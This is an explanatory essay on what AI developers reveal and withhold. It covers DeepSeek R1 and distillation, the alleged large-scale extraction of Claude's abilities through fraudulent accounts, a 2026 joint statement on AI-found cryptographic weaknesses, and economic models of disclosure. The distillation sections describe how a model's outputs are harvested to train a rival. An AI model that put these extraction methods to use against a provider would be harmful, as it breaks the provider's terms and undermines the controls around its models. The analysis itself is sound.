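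The remaining explanation is that DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. In January 2025, the press reported that OpenAI researchers suspected this. DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged training the base model on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included those answers on purpose.

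Two pieces of evidence suggest that R1 did not need such copying. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, another referee, told Scientific American that other laboratories' replication attempts had shown that the recipe was probably good enough by itself, though he could not be completely sure what DeepSeek had done. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 existed, so the model could not have picked up long reasoning from o1. DeepSeek's version scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own version, which was trained to follow instructions. R1 scored 79.8%, but it is a much larger model.

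The experiment's results include a score on the 2025 AIME, so DeepSeek did at least some of the testing after OpenAI's announcement. If all of the experiment had come before the announcement, as the paper's wording could suggest, it would be strong evidence that DeepSeek was already pursuing the same approach.

The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek already had most of the ingredients and that o1 made it more confident or quicker. DeepSeek hasn't published the dated experiment records that outsiders would need to tell how much quicker, or the full training data they would need to rule out that it used OpenAI's outputs.

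### How distillation works

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one is the student. In the version that matters for rivals, a developer:

1. collects a large set of questions, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks;
2. sends them to the teacher and saves its answers, with the reasoning if the teacher shows it;
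3. discards answers that are wrong or unreadable;
4. trains the student to predict the saved text one token at a time, just as it learned to predict ordinary text.

In the original form of distillation, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible next token. These contain more information than the finished text because they also show which other tokens were likely. A rival that uses a commercial service usually gets only the text.

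Developers can pass on a model's abilities using only the text of its answers. Guo and colleagues trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, roughly 4 billion tokens, that DeepSeek had prepared for R1. For comparison, they also trained one of these models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, with extended reinforcement learning instead of those examples.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
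|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 49.9% |

The smallest distilled model scored much higher than GPT-4o on competition mathematics but much lower on science. A distilled model can look closer to the frontier than it is if the tests happen to cover the skills it copied.

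Distillation gives the student's developer a model that can do many of the things the teacher can do, but it does not show which rewards and practice problems produced those abilities or what the teacher's developer had already tried without success. The student's developer still needs that knowledge to build something better than the teacher. Guo and colleagues concluded that going further may require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI likewise expects that followers will have to do much of their own reinforcement learning.

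OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning makes distillation harder because the reasoning contains most of what a student model learns from. The average mathematics example in DeepSeek's set is about 6,100 tokens long, whereas the answer to an AIME problem is a whole number below 1,000. A student model trained only on that number has no steps to imitate. But a rival can still buy o1's answers and use them to mark its own model's attempts, and GRPO requires little more than those marks.

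Hiding o1's reasoning also prevents users and independent researchers from checking how the model reached its answer. DeepSeek instead chose to show R1's reasoning, and the license lets anyone train new models on R1's output.

### Accusations of copying

In February 2026 Anthropic made a more detailed accusation than the one against R1. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had run "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract the abilities of Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

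If an exchange contained about 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumed, MiniMax would have collected at least 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distill R1. DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of those alleged, would have collected 1.5 billion tokens. That is about a third as much as it used to distill R1, and could still be a useful amount of training data.

However, the counts measure how much text the companies collected, not how much their models improved. They also come from a competitor, though one with account records that outsiders lack. And because the accusation concerns Claude, it is weak evidence of how DeepSeek made R1 a year earlier.

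Other investigators have compared the words and phrases that each model overuses, looking for signs that one was trained on another's outputs. Some of this work suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on the outputs of OpenAI's models to those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models. Models trained on the same web pages may sound alike even if none was trained on another's outputs.

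Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate technique, and notes that leading developers distill their own models to make cheaper ones. It objects in this case because, it says, the three companies broke its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions. Fortune (2026) therefore also covered the question of where standard industry practice ends.

A developer that wants to stop distillation can screen its customers, hide more of what its models write, or sell its best model only to customers it trusts. Each measure shuts out people who did not intend to copy anything, and the last also reduces the developer's revenue.

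### How long a lead lasts

Distillation probably shortens a leader's advantage without removing it. Epoch AI estimates, with little confidence, that it lets a follower approach the leader's broad abilities with several times less computing power, but many followers have a larger computing gap than that. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI thinks copying the leaders' methods does not close the rest of the gap, because the leaders also copy the followers, especially when the followers publish.

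When o1 appeared, it was far ahead of any model the public could download. In a separate Epoch AI comparison, it scored 20 percentage points higher than the best such model, Microsoft's Phi-4, on GPQA Diamond and 29 points higher on a set of hard mathematics problems. R1 removed most of that lead within weeks. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed the frontier by a roughly constant interval over longer periods. In late 2026 the best open models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years because export controls limit China's supply of chips. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may be widening.

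As the case of o1 shows, the length of such a lag depends on which events one measures between, so it is a mistake to read it as how long a secret lasted.

| Starting point | End point | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces o1 | Anthropic reproduces the approach, by hearsay | About two weeks |
| OpenAI announces o1 | DeepSeek previews a smaller reasoning model | Two months |
| OpenAI announces o1 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Four months |
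| OpenAI's December 2024 version of o1 | R1 matches it on AIME | About one month |
| OpenAI gets the method to work | DeepSeek releases R1 | Unknown, but over four months |

Whether R1 had caught up with o1 also depends on the test. R1 equaled the December version of o1 in mathematics but trailed it by four points on GPQA Diamond and by 17 points on a test of factual recall.

A follower can also stay behind after it learns the leader's method. Even if it learned the whole method on the day of release, it would still have to train a model, and Epoch AI points out that a three-month training run gives the leader three more months to move ahead. A follower short of chips could know the whole method and still stay behind indefinitely. Conversely, DeepSeek matched o1's mathematics scores without revealing, or necessarily knowing, how OpenAI had trained o1.

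Release dates are an even poorer guide to what rivals can do in private, as with DeepMind's Gopher. If Anthropic did reproduce o1's approach within two weeks, OpenAI may have overestimated its lead.

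## The 2026 cryptography statement: announcing a result while withholding the method

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The public had no way to test this discovery, whereas when OpenAI announced o1, anyone could pay to use the model and see how good it was at mathematics.

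Much of that cryptography relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. The computer scientist Mario Gongora, in *Digital security*, gives the example of multiplying two very large prime numbers. A computer does this instantly but would take impractically long to work out the primes from their product. The widely used RSA system depends on this difficulty, and elliptic curve cryptography depends on a different problem of the same sort. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve both, so the US standards agency NIST has approved "post-quantum" replacements that use other mathematics.

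| | What the companies revealed | What they withheld |
|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses | They lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed | Which algorithms have them |
| Severity | No immediate threat to the public, and no effect on NIST's post-quantum standards | What an attack would cost, and when it might become practical |
| The discovery | Each company made it separately, in recent months | The methods, the models and the exact dates |
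| The response | They told the US government promptly, and will move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027 instead of several years later | What they and the government agreed to leave out |

OpenAI had told its rivals what o1 could do. Here the two companies withheld part of the result itself, telling readers that something was weak but not what it was.

### Ten days of rumor

Anthropic had been much more open about earlier discoveries. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. In November Anthropic wrote four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. It sent them to outside cryptographers on November 16 and published them on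 November 30, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. One of those cryptographers, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, found that the attack in the papers would need far too much computation to be practical. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* quotes him as saying that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needed.

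Rumors spread before the papers came out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, dates them from November 25, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly holding back cryptographic "bombshells". Four days later the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper, posted a hash of its title to show that he knew it without revealing it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. Nobody can reverse the computation, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. Hoskinson had not added random characters to make guessing harder, and by the next morning someone had found the title.

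There was a second discovery, although the lattice papers had seemed to settle the matter. Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* relays a *Financial Times* report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to restrict such research before the rumors began. On December 2 the NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, and called these, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters the next day that the discovery was new and "valid".

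### How a message gets its meaning

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest case of communication in 1969 as a game between a sender and a receiver. The sender sees which of two states holds, such as whether a cipher is weak or sound, and then shows a red or green flag. The receiver sees only the flag and has to decide which state holds. Both players get 1 point if the receiver is right and nothing otherwise.

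| | Receiver reads red as weak, green as sound | Receiver reads red as sound, green as weak |
|---|---|---|
| Sender shows red for weak, green for sound | 1 | 0 |
| Sender shows green for weak, red for sound | 0 | 1 |

The two codes that score 1 are both equilibria, and neither is better. The colors mean nothing in themselves. Players who get a point for every correct guess will eventually settle on one of the codes. If the sender shows red in both states, the receiver learns nothing.

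Rosenstock builds on this game to explain what AI companies communicate. If one message is harder to send and one state is less likely, the players do best to keep the harder message for the less likely state. Silence is easy, and from a company it normally means that nothing unusual has happened. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) notes that joint statements by these two rivals are rare, so even before reading the details, readers had reason to think something unusual had happened.

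Rosenstock also argues that the meaning of a message depends on the messages the sender could have sent and didn't. OpenAI and Anthropic gave an assurance about the post-quantum standards but not about RSA or elliptic curves, and many readers will have noticed. Similarly, once a company has denied one false rumor, people may start to treat its silence about the next one as confirmation. On December 4, Mark Chen of OpenAI denied a hoax about a proof that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can.

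When there are more possible situations than messages, at least one message has to cover several situations. The NSA and two other US agencies wrote on December 2 that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". That would be true of both an attack that works today against a few systems and one that will work against most systems in two years. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* took the sentence to contradict the NSA's own "significant threat". Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the two statements answered different questions. Spies can store encrypted data now and read it when an attack becomes practical, so an attack that is years away already matters to anyone whose secrets must last that long.

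A true statement can also mislead by what it omits. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that listeners assume a speaker is giving them as much information as the conversation requires. Rosenstock's example is a company that advertises its product's good score on one measure and leaves out its bad score on a related one.

Anthropic's announcement on November 30 had a similar effect, intentionally or not. The company wrote that its lattice results had no practical consequences for today's security systems. This was true of those results, but the public had spent days asking whether AI had broken the encryption in everyday use, and many took the announcement to mean that it had not. On December 3, Knodel (2026) still wrote in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that there was plenty of time to migrate. If the *Financial Times* has the order of events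 right, Anthropic already knew about the other discovery.

Rosenstock warns against treating every misleading signal as deliberate deception. In this case, Anthropic was consulting the US government about what to disclose and when, so it may not have been free to add the missing sentence.

### What each reader could infer

Rival laboratories learned that a frontier model can find new weaknesses in working cryptography, and they learned much more from two companies succeeding than they would have from one. Suppose Cedar, one of the invented developers, initially thinks such weaknesses are equally likely to be easy or hard to find. A developer that looks has a 50% chance of finding one if they are easy to find and a 5% chance if they are hard. If two developers look and only one succeeds, Cedar should be 84% sure that the weaknesses are easy to find. If both succeed, it should be 99% sure,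 and it will probably use its own best model to look for them.

The calculation assumes that the two searches were independent, but they may not have been. Both companies' models learned from much the same mathematical literature, and one company may have started looking because it had heard about the other. The exact dates would help to settle this, but the companies withheld them. They also didn't say whether they had found the same weakness. Cedar also can't tell whether Google found one. Google backed the government's call for faster migration on December 2 but did not sign the December 5 statement, which could mean that it had not looked, had found nothing, or had told the government privately.

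Within days, people who knew more than the public had helped attackers narrow down where to look. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that AI companies had briefed him. Gongora reports that when someone asked what was affected, Prince replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography." According to Mowshowitz, Google and Mozilla announced on December 3 that they would move away from P-256, a common elliptic curve. Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) cites press reports that RSA-2048, the standard at the center of the rumors, was not at immediate risk. An attacker might conclude that elliptic curves are the place to start. That could easily be wrong, since Google and Mozilla may have had other reasons for the change, but an attacker with a strong model would lose only some computing time by trying.

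The NSA gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, and it learned of the weaknesses before the public did. Whatever the NSA actually plans, a rival government may suspect that it will exploit the weaknesses for as long as they last, and may speed up its own search in response.

Ordinary users and most organizations needed the method least, because the advice was the same with or without it. The NSA told the operators of national security systems to list where they use vulnerable algorithms and start replacing them. British officials told the public to keep devices up to date. The timetables were harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic chose the first half of 2027, while the NCSC kept its targets of 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for everything else, which Whitehouse called sufficient. The companies may have been more worried than the NCSC, or software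 companies may be able to move faster than a railway. In LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk' as spy chiefs and tech bosses*, Whitehouse compares the work to fixing the Y2K bug.

Investors had to trade on guesses. *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (The Block, 2026) reported two explanations that the cryptocurrency investor Nic Carter offered after the NSA's warning. Either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves, or the NSA was reacting to the lattice papers. He also noticed that the NSA was still recommending lattice-based standards, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought lattices were broken. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic ruled out the second explanation when they wrote that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. The first explanation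 was the alarming one for Bitcoin owners, because Bitcoin's signatures rely on an elliptic curve. Sabah reported sharp swings in cryptocurrency prices and a rise in the shares of cybersecurity companies.

### Signals that are hard to fake

A skeptic could ask why anyone believed the companies, since Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and a company whose models can weaken the internet's codes looks powerful. Rosenstock argues that explicit statements of good intentions prove little by themselves, because a company with bad intentions can make the same ones. A signal is more convincing if it is hard to fake. For example, gazelles that see a predator often leap high into the air, which a slow or sick gazelle cannot do. By contrast, some harmless frogs have the same bright warning colors as poisonous frogs and get the same protection.

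A costly action can also make a claim believable, provided that the action is worthwhile only if the claim is true. Suppose that moving all its systems to new cryptography early costs Alder 50, and that being believed is worth 30. If Alder knows of a real weakness, the move also saves it an expected loss of 40, so it gains 20 overall. If it is bluffing, it avoids no such loss and ends up losing 20. Alder's move therefore gives Birch some evidence that the weakness is real.

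The companies' promise to migrate by mid-2027 is a weak signal of this kind for now, because they have not finished the work and quantum computers would have forced them to do it eventually. The confirmations from the NSA and the NCSC are stronger evidence, since both agencies employ cryptographers and neither was selling an AI model. The July papers are also evidence, because they showed that Anthropic's models could do serious cryptographic research.

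Whether the companies could have proved their claim without revealing the method depends on how strong the attack is. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a complete attack is very easy to check. The HAWK attack, for example, ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone could run the code and see it recover keys. A developer with an attack like that could also keep the code secret and prove its claim by decrypting messages that strangers had prepared.

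A result that only makes an attack somewhat faster, like Anthropic's result on AES, has no such demonstration. Green thinks computer-checked proofs can help, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what people take it to mean. Zero-knowledge proofs can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why, but the statement itself has to be public, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not want to name the algorithm.

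### Two laboratories with private warnings

The companies' warning was about other people's systems. A warning that a rival should slow down is much harder to believe. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at ICML in 2026, examines this problem. In the model, two competing laboratories each have a private early-warning system that produces evidence about the risk from future AI. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

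The first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. In the model, the laboratories fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for acting. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a trap can arise. Suppose a catastrophe caused by its own model would cost Alder 100, and a safety project costing 10 would prevent it. With no rival, Alder should start the project once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. But if Birch carries on while Alder stops to do the project, Alder also loses 30 in market position, so its threshold rises to 40%. Birch faces the same choice. If both are warned that the chance is 25%, neither starts the project, though each would have done so without a rival.

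Now suppose both had already begun their projects when the warning came. Neither is losing ground, so each still has a threshold of 10%, and both carry on. (This assumes that pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped is worth little. If it is worth a lot, the projects collapse as well.) The same 25% warning therefore leads to caution or racing, depending on what the two were doing when it arrived.

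Sharing evidence might get both to slow down together, but Alder would gain if Birch slowed down alone, so Birch has reason to suspect that Alder is exaggerating. The model's second result is that selectively disclosing evidence to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence.

Suppose that each of Alder's tests raises an alarm 60% of the time if a model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. Birch starts by putting the chance that the model is dangerous at 10%, and Alder then shows it three alarms. If Alder ran only three tests, Birch should raise its estimate to 96%. If Alder ran 20 tests and would have shown three alarms whenever it got at least three, Birch should raise its estimate to only 26%, because a safe model would produce three or more alarms about a third of the time. If Birch can't find out how many tests Alder ran, it will discount honest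 warnings too.

The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself. It also examines whether current early-warning systems are strategy-proof, meaning a laboratory gains nothing by misreporting, and offers a simplified way to score warnings.

OpenAI and Anthropic fit this conclusion well. Each had found weaknesses of its own, so each had good reason to believe the other, and the two rivals were able to issue a warning together. They also lost little by believing each other, since neither had much left to hide about whether such discoveries were possible. The condition is awkward because a rival that can almost check a discovery is also close to being able to make it.

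Other companies fit the model less well. According to Sabah, technology companies that had received briefings, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, asked the government for more detail. Google announced its move away from P-256 even though the companies evidently did not have all the information they wanted. Two differences from the model probably explain this. The NSA and the NCSC could vouch for the discovery, whereas the model has only two laboratories. The companies also already needed to make the change the warning called for, and making it would not put them behind OpenAI or Anthropic. A rival seems to need its own way to check a warning mainly when acting on a false one would make it lose the race and no neutral party can confirm the claim.

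The NSA's request to the two companies was closer to the model's hard case, because the agency asked them to hold back. *The New York Times*, as relayed by Khaleej Times, reported that the agency asked them to suspend cryptography research, while Head Topics reports that it asked them to confine the research to tightly defined teams working closely with the agency. The companies responded in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and Khaleej Times took this to mean that the research was continuing. The companies also restricted access to the findings, so they may have accepted part of the request.

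They certainly believed the evidence, because it was their own, yet they apparently continued. This is consistent with the trap, in which even convincing warnings don't make anyone stop. It is also consistent with their own explanation, that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. But a laboratory could give the same reason for continuing at almost any level of risk, because there will nearly always be an adversary who might not stop.

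### Who should check

The case for withholding the method is strong. Organizations need years to replace their cryptography, and the NSA warns that some devices have algorithms built in so deeply that the hardware itself must be replaced. Until they finish, anyone could use a published method against them.

However, the method will probably not stay secret until the migration is complete. DeepSeek matched o1's mathematics scores four months after OpenAI announced the model, and the NCSC does not expect even the most important British services to finish migrating before 2031. Others might also steal the method rather than rediscover it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten* points out that AI companies have themselves proved hackable. Withholding the method gives organizations more time to migrate, and the benefit depends on how quickly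 they use it.

The main objection is that outsiders cannot judge the claim. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on cryptography, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger, and the two companies cited her in their defense. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports her view that the findings do not show that current encryption is failing. But the public trusts stress-testing largely because cryptographers publish their attacks and others can see how much safety margin is left. A secret test can improve a system without giving outsiders that reassurance.

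Withholding only the serious results also distorts the public record. None of the attacks that Anthropic published in July and November threatened a system in use. Anyone who judged AI's codebreaking ability from those papers would have underestimated it. The December statement showed that such an estimate was too low, but not by how much.

Eurasia Review proposes that independent groups publish short, dated assessments of what is known, what remains confidential and what people should do. Its model is the reporting on the asteroid 2024 YR4. In February 2025 the European Space Agency put the chance of an impact at 2.8%, then cut it to 0.001% a week later as observations improved, and published both figures. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which assessed Anthropic's lattice papers and found no practical attack, could do the same for cryptography. A few of its members could study the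 withheld methods and publish only a verdict on how serious they are.

This has its own risks. Hoskinson's hash shows how easily a briefing can leak, and a precise estimate of an attack's cost would help criminals decide whether to attempt it. A rough verdict, such as whether a government could carry out the attack today, would reveal less. It would also give the public what it most lacks, an independent judgment of how severe the weaknesses are. The confirmations from the NSA and the NCSC give outsiders good reason to believe that the weaknesses are real, but to judge their severity, outsiders still depend on companies and agencies that all want to prevent a panic.

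## Economic models of what innovators reveal and hide

OpenAI and Anthropic did not need anyone to pay for the weaknesses they had found, and government agencies could vouch for them. An innovator that wants to sell an idea has a harder problem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer cannot judge an idea's worth without seeing it, and after seeing it has no reason to pay.

Suppose Alder, which can train a model with a quarter of the usual computing power, offers to sell its method to Birch. Birch can't tell whether the method works unless Alder explains it, but once Alder does, Birch can use it without paying.

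*The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) explains why an ordinary contract often fails to protect someone selling an idea. A court can rarely establish who gave an idea to whom, especially if the buyer could plausibly have thought of it alone. Describing the idea precisely enough to write the contract may also give it away. Economists have since studied how innovators can get paid despite these problems, and several of their answers involve partial disclosure.

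### Convincing investors

*Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) models firms that can show outsiders what they know only by releasing information that competitors can use. As Anton and Yao describe the model, a firm that publishes part of its knowledge can raise money more cheaply but makes its competitors more likely to succeed. A strong firm therefore reveals just enough for investors to tell it apart from weaker ones.

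In an example with invented numbers, a developer called Alder needs to raise 12 from investors, who will receive a share of a prize worth 100 if Alder wins it. A strong Alder has a 60% chance of winning and a weak Alder has a 30% chance, but investors cannot tell which it is. They ask for a share worth 12 on average, which is 20% of the prize if they believe Alder is strong and 40% if they believe it is weak. Each research result that Alder publishes helps its rivals and lowers its own chance of winning by 4 percentage points.

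The table gives the amount that Alder keeps on average if investors believe it is strong.

| Results published | Strong Alder keeps | Weak Alder keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 44.0 | 20.4 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 16.9 |
| 3 | 36.0 | 13.5 |

If Alder is weak, it keeps 18 by publishing nothing and accepting the worse terms. It would publish one result to pass for strong, but not two, so investors can infer that a developer that publishes two is strong. If Alder is strong, it publishes two and keeps 40, compared with 36 if it published nothing and investors took it for weak. It has no reason to publish a third.

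The example works because each disclosed result lowers a weak developer's chances by the same amount as a strong one's. If each result instead lowered both developers' chances by the same proportion, the example would fail, because disclosing enough results to deter the weak developer would make the strong one lose more than it gained.

AI developers with a finished product can raise money while revealing less to rivals, because investors can try a model without learning how the developer trained it. They still reveal something, since a rival can also buy access and train its own model on the answers. Bhattacharya and Ritter's theory better fits a new company whose founders have only their research to show.

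### Selling an idea in two parts

Anton and Yao propose a way around Arrow's paradox. A seller faces two competing buyers, each of which might produce an innovation without help. A buyer makes a profit only if it succeeds and the other fails. The seller tells both buyers part of its idea for free, and then they bid for exclusive access to the rest. The contract depends only on the winning bidder's profit, which a court can check. The seller receives a large payment if that buyer makes the profit and forfeits a bond, a sum it has put at risk, if the buyer does not.

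Suppose the profit is 100, each buyer has a 20% chance of success without the seller's idea, and the whole idea would raise that chance to 60%. These numbers are invented, but the results follow from Anton and Yao's formulas. The seller can afford a bond of 10. In equilibrium, it reveals enough to raise both buyers' chances to 40%. The winning buyer then learns the rest of the idea and has a 36% chance of being the only one to succeed. It promises to pay the seller about 73 if that happens and keeps the bond otherwise, so the seller expects to gain 20.

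Suppose a bluffer has an idea that could raise a buyer's chance of success only to 40%. It could reveal the whole idea and pretend to be holding more back. But the buyer would then have only a 24% chance of succeeding alone, and the bluffer would lose its bond so often that it could expect to make only 10, the same amount it could have made honestly.

The general formula for the seller's expected payment is:

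bond × (chance with the whole idea − chance without it) ÷ chance without it

This holds for bonds up to the profit multiplied by the buyer's chance of earning it without the idea, which is 20 in the example. A seller who posts a bond of 20 reveals nothing in advance and receives 40, the full value of the idea, while a seller who posts no bond has to reveal everything and gets nothing. A poor inventor therefore reveals more in advance than a rich one with the same idea.

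Anton and Yao's examples of a bond include a low salary combined with stock options. An AI researcher who joins a rival on such terms risks income on the value of what they know. The model fits the leading developers less well, since they mostly want to keep their methods from each other rather than sell them.

### Which inventions stay secret

A strong patent would also solve Arrow's problem, because a buyer who had read the idea would still need permission to use it. But many patents are weak. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) models an innovator who finds a cheaper way to make a product and a competitor who decides whether to copy what the innovator reveals and risk paying damages. The competitor has to judge how large the improvement is from what the innovator discloses.

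| Size of the invention | What the innovator does | What the competitor does |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Patents it and reveals everything | Keeps its old method, because the saving is not worth a lawsuit |
| Medium | Patents it and reveals part | Copies that part and expects to pay damages, much as if it had bought a license |
| Large | Takes no patent, reveals part and relies mainly on secrecy | Copies the revealed part freely |

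Innovators keep large inventions secret in this way only if the law gives weak protection. Anton and Yao measure protection by the chance that a court finds infringement multiplied by the royalty it then awards, as a share of the product's price. A 50% chance of a 20% royalty gives protection of 10%. The result in the last row of the table holds only if this figure is below a third and costs meet some conditions.

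Even the owner of a large invention reveals something, so that its competitor will see how strong it is and produce less. Ford may have had this motive between 1913 and 1915, when it let journalists describe its moving assembly line in detail. One series of articles became a 440-page book, which still left out some of what a competitor would have needed.

But with weak protection, the innovator can't drive its competitor out of the market, however large the invention. To keep a big enough advantage to do so, it would have to reveal very little, and a firm with a much smaller invention could then reveal just as much and claim the same advantage.

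Developers train models in private, and patent owners find it particularly hard to detect that someone has copied a process. Patents therefore give AI developers only weak protection, which in theory makes secrecy attractive for large advances. OpenAI's publication of GPT-3's method is a counterexample, since GPT-3 was a large advance, but the company's secrecy about GPT-4 fits the theory better.

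### Making a rival quit

A leader may also disclose a result in the hope that its rival will give up. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004 working paper, published in a journal in 2008) models two firms that first do research and then decide whether to pay for development. The leader finishes its research first and knows how promising its result is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It chooses whether to develop the result and whether to publish it. The follower then finishes its own research and decides whether to develop its result, without seeing whether the leader has gone on to development.

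Publishing helps the follower if the leader's result is better than its own. It also shows that the leader is committed, because a leader that meant to quit would not publish. The follower therefore expects to share the market and may decide that development is not worth the cost.

Suppose development costs 0.6 and a firm's final product is worth, on average, the midpoint between its research result and 1. If both firms finish, each earns 80% of what its product would have earned alone. A follower will then continue with a result of at least 0.2 if it is sure the leader has quit, but it needs at least 0.5 if it is sure the leader has continued.

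The leader's choice then depends on how much the follower can learn from a published result. If the follower can close only 30% of the gap between its own result and the leader's, the leader quits with a result below about 0.33 and publishes anything better. If the follower can close 80%, the leader still quits below 0.33, but it publishes only results up to about 0.54 and keeps better ones secret. Publishing a result of 0.45 can only discourage followers, because it cannot lift any of them to the 0.5 they need. Publishing 0.9, however, would lift a follower from 0.2 to 0.76 and bring in a competitor that would otherwise have quit.

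Other costs and degrees of competition lead to different behavior:

| Development cost | Competition if both finish | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Not too strong | Always continues and publishes nothing, because nothing would make the follower quit |
| Medium | Weak | Publishes middling results, and keeps the best secret unless the follower could learn little from them |
| Medium | Strong | Always continues and publishes nothing, because the follower already assumes that it will continue |
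| High | Moderate or strong | Continues only with good results and publishes them, because even with help the follower could not profit alongside it |

If costs are high and competition is strong, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader stays silent and the follower quits anyway.

The leading AI developers most resemble the firms in the top row. Training costs them a great deal, but they seem to expect a prize so much larger than the cost that a rival's good result won't make them quit. GPT-3 did not deter DeepMind, and o1 did not deter DeepSeek. Deterrence may work better on a smaller company that is still deciding whether to pay for a large training run. Gill also assumes that the leader can disclose only true results that the follower can check, which excludes false or uncheckable boasts that might start a race.

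### Announcing only that an invention exists

In Gill's model, the leader has to publish its actual result. Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, study firms that announce a patent application, which reveals that an invention exists but not how to make it. The US patent office normally publishes applications after 18 months, so until then competitors may not know about the invention unless the firm tells them.

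The news may put off a competitor that fears infringing the patent. But it also shows that the problem has a solution, and this matters more if the two firms' research is similar. Suppose the follower gives its own project a 50% chance of success, and similarity runs from 0 to 1. After an announcement, it revises its estimate to:

(1 − similarity) × 50% + similarity × 100%

The estimate rises to 60% if the similarity is 0.2 and to 90% if it is 0.8. At 90%, the follower may start a project it would not otherwise have attempted.

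An announcement also affects sales before the patent office publishes the application. If firms compete over how much they produce, a follower that learns of the leader's advantage tends to produce less, which helps the leader. If they compete on price, the follower tends to lower its prices, which hurts the leader. Angenendt and Ganglmair therefore predicted more announcements in industries where firms compete over how much they produce, and more where firms' research is less alike.

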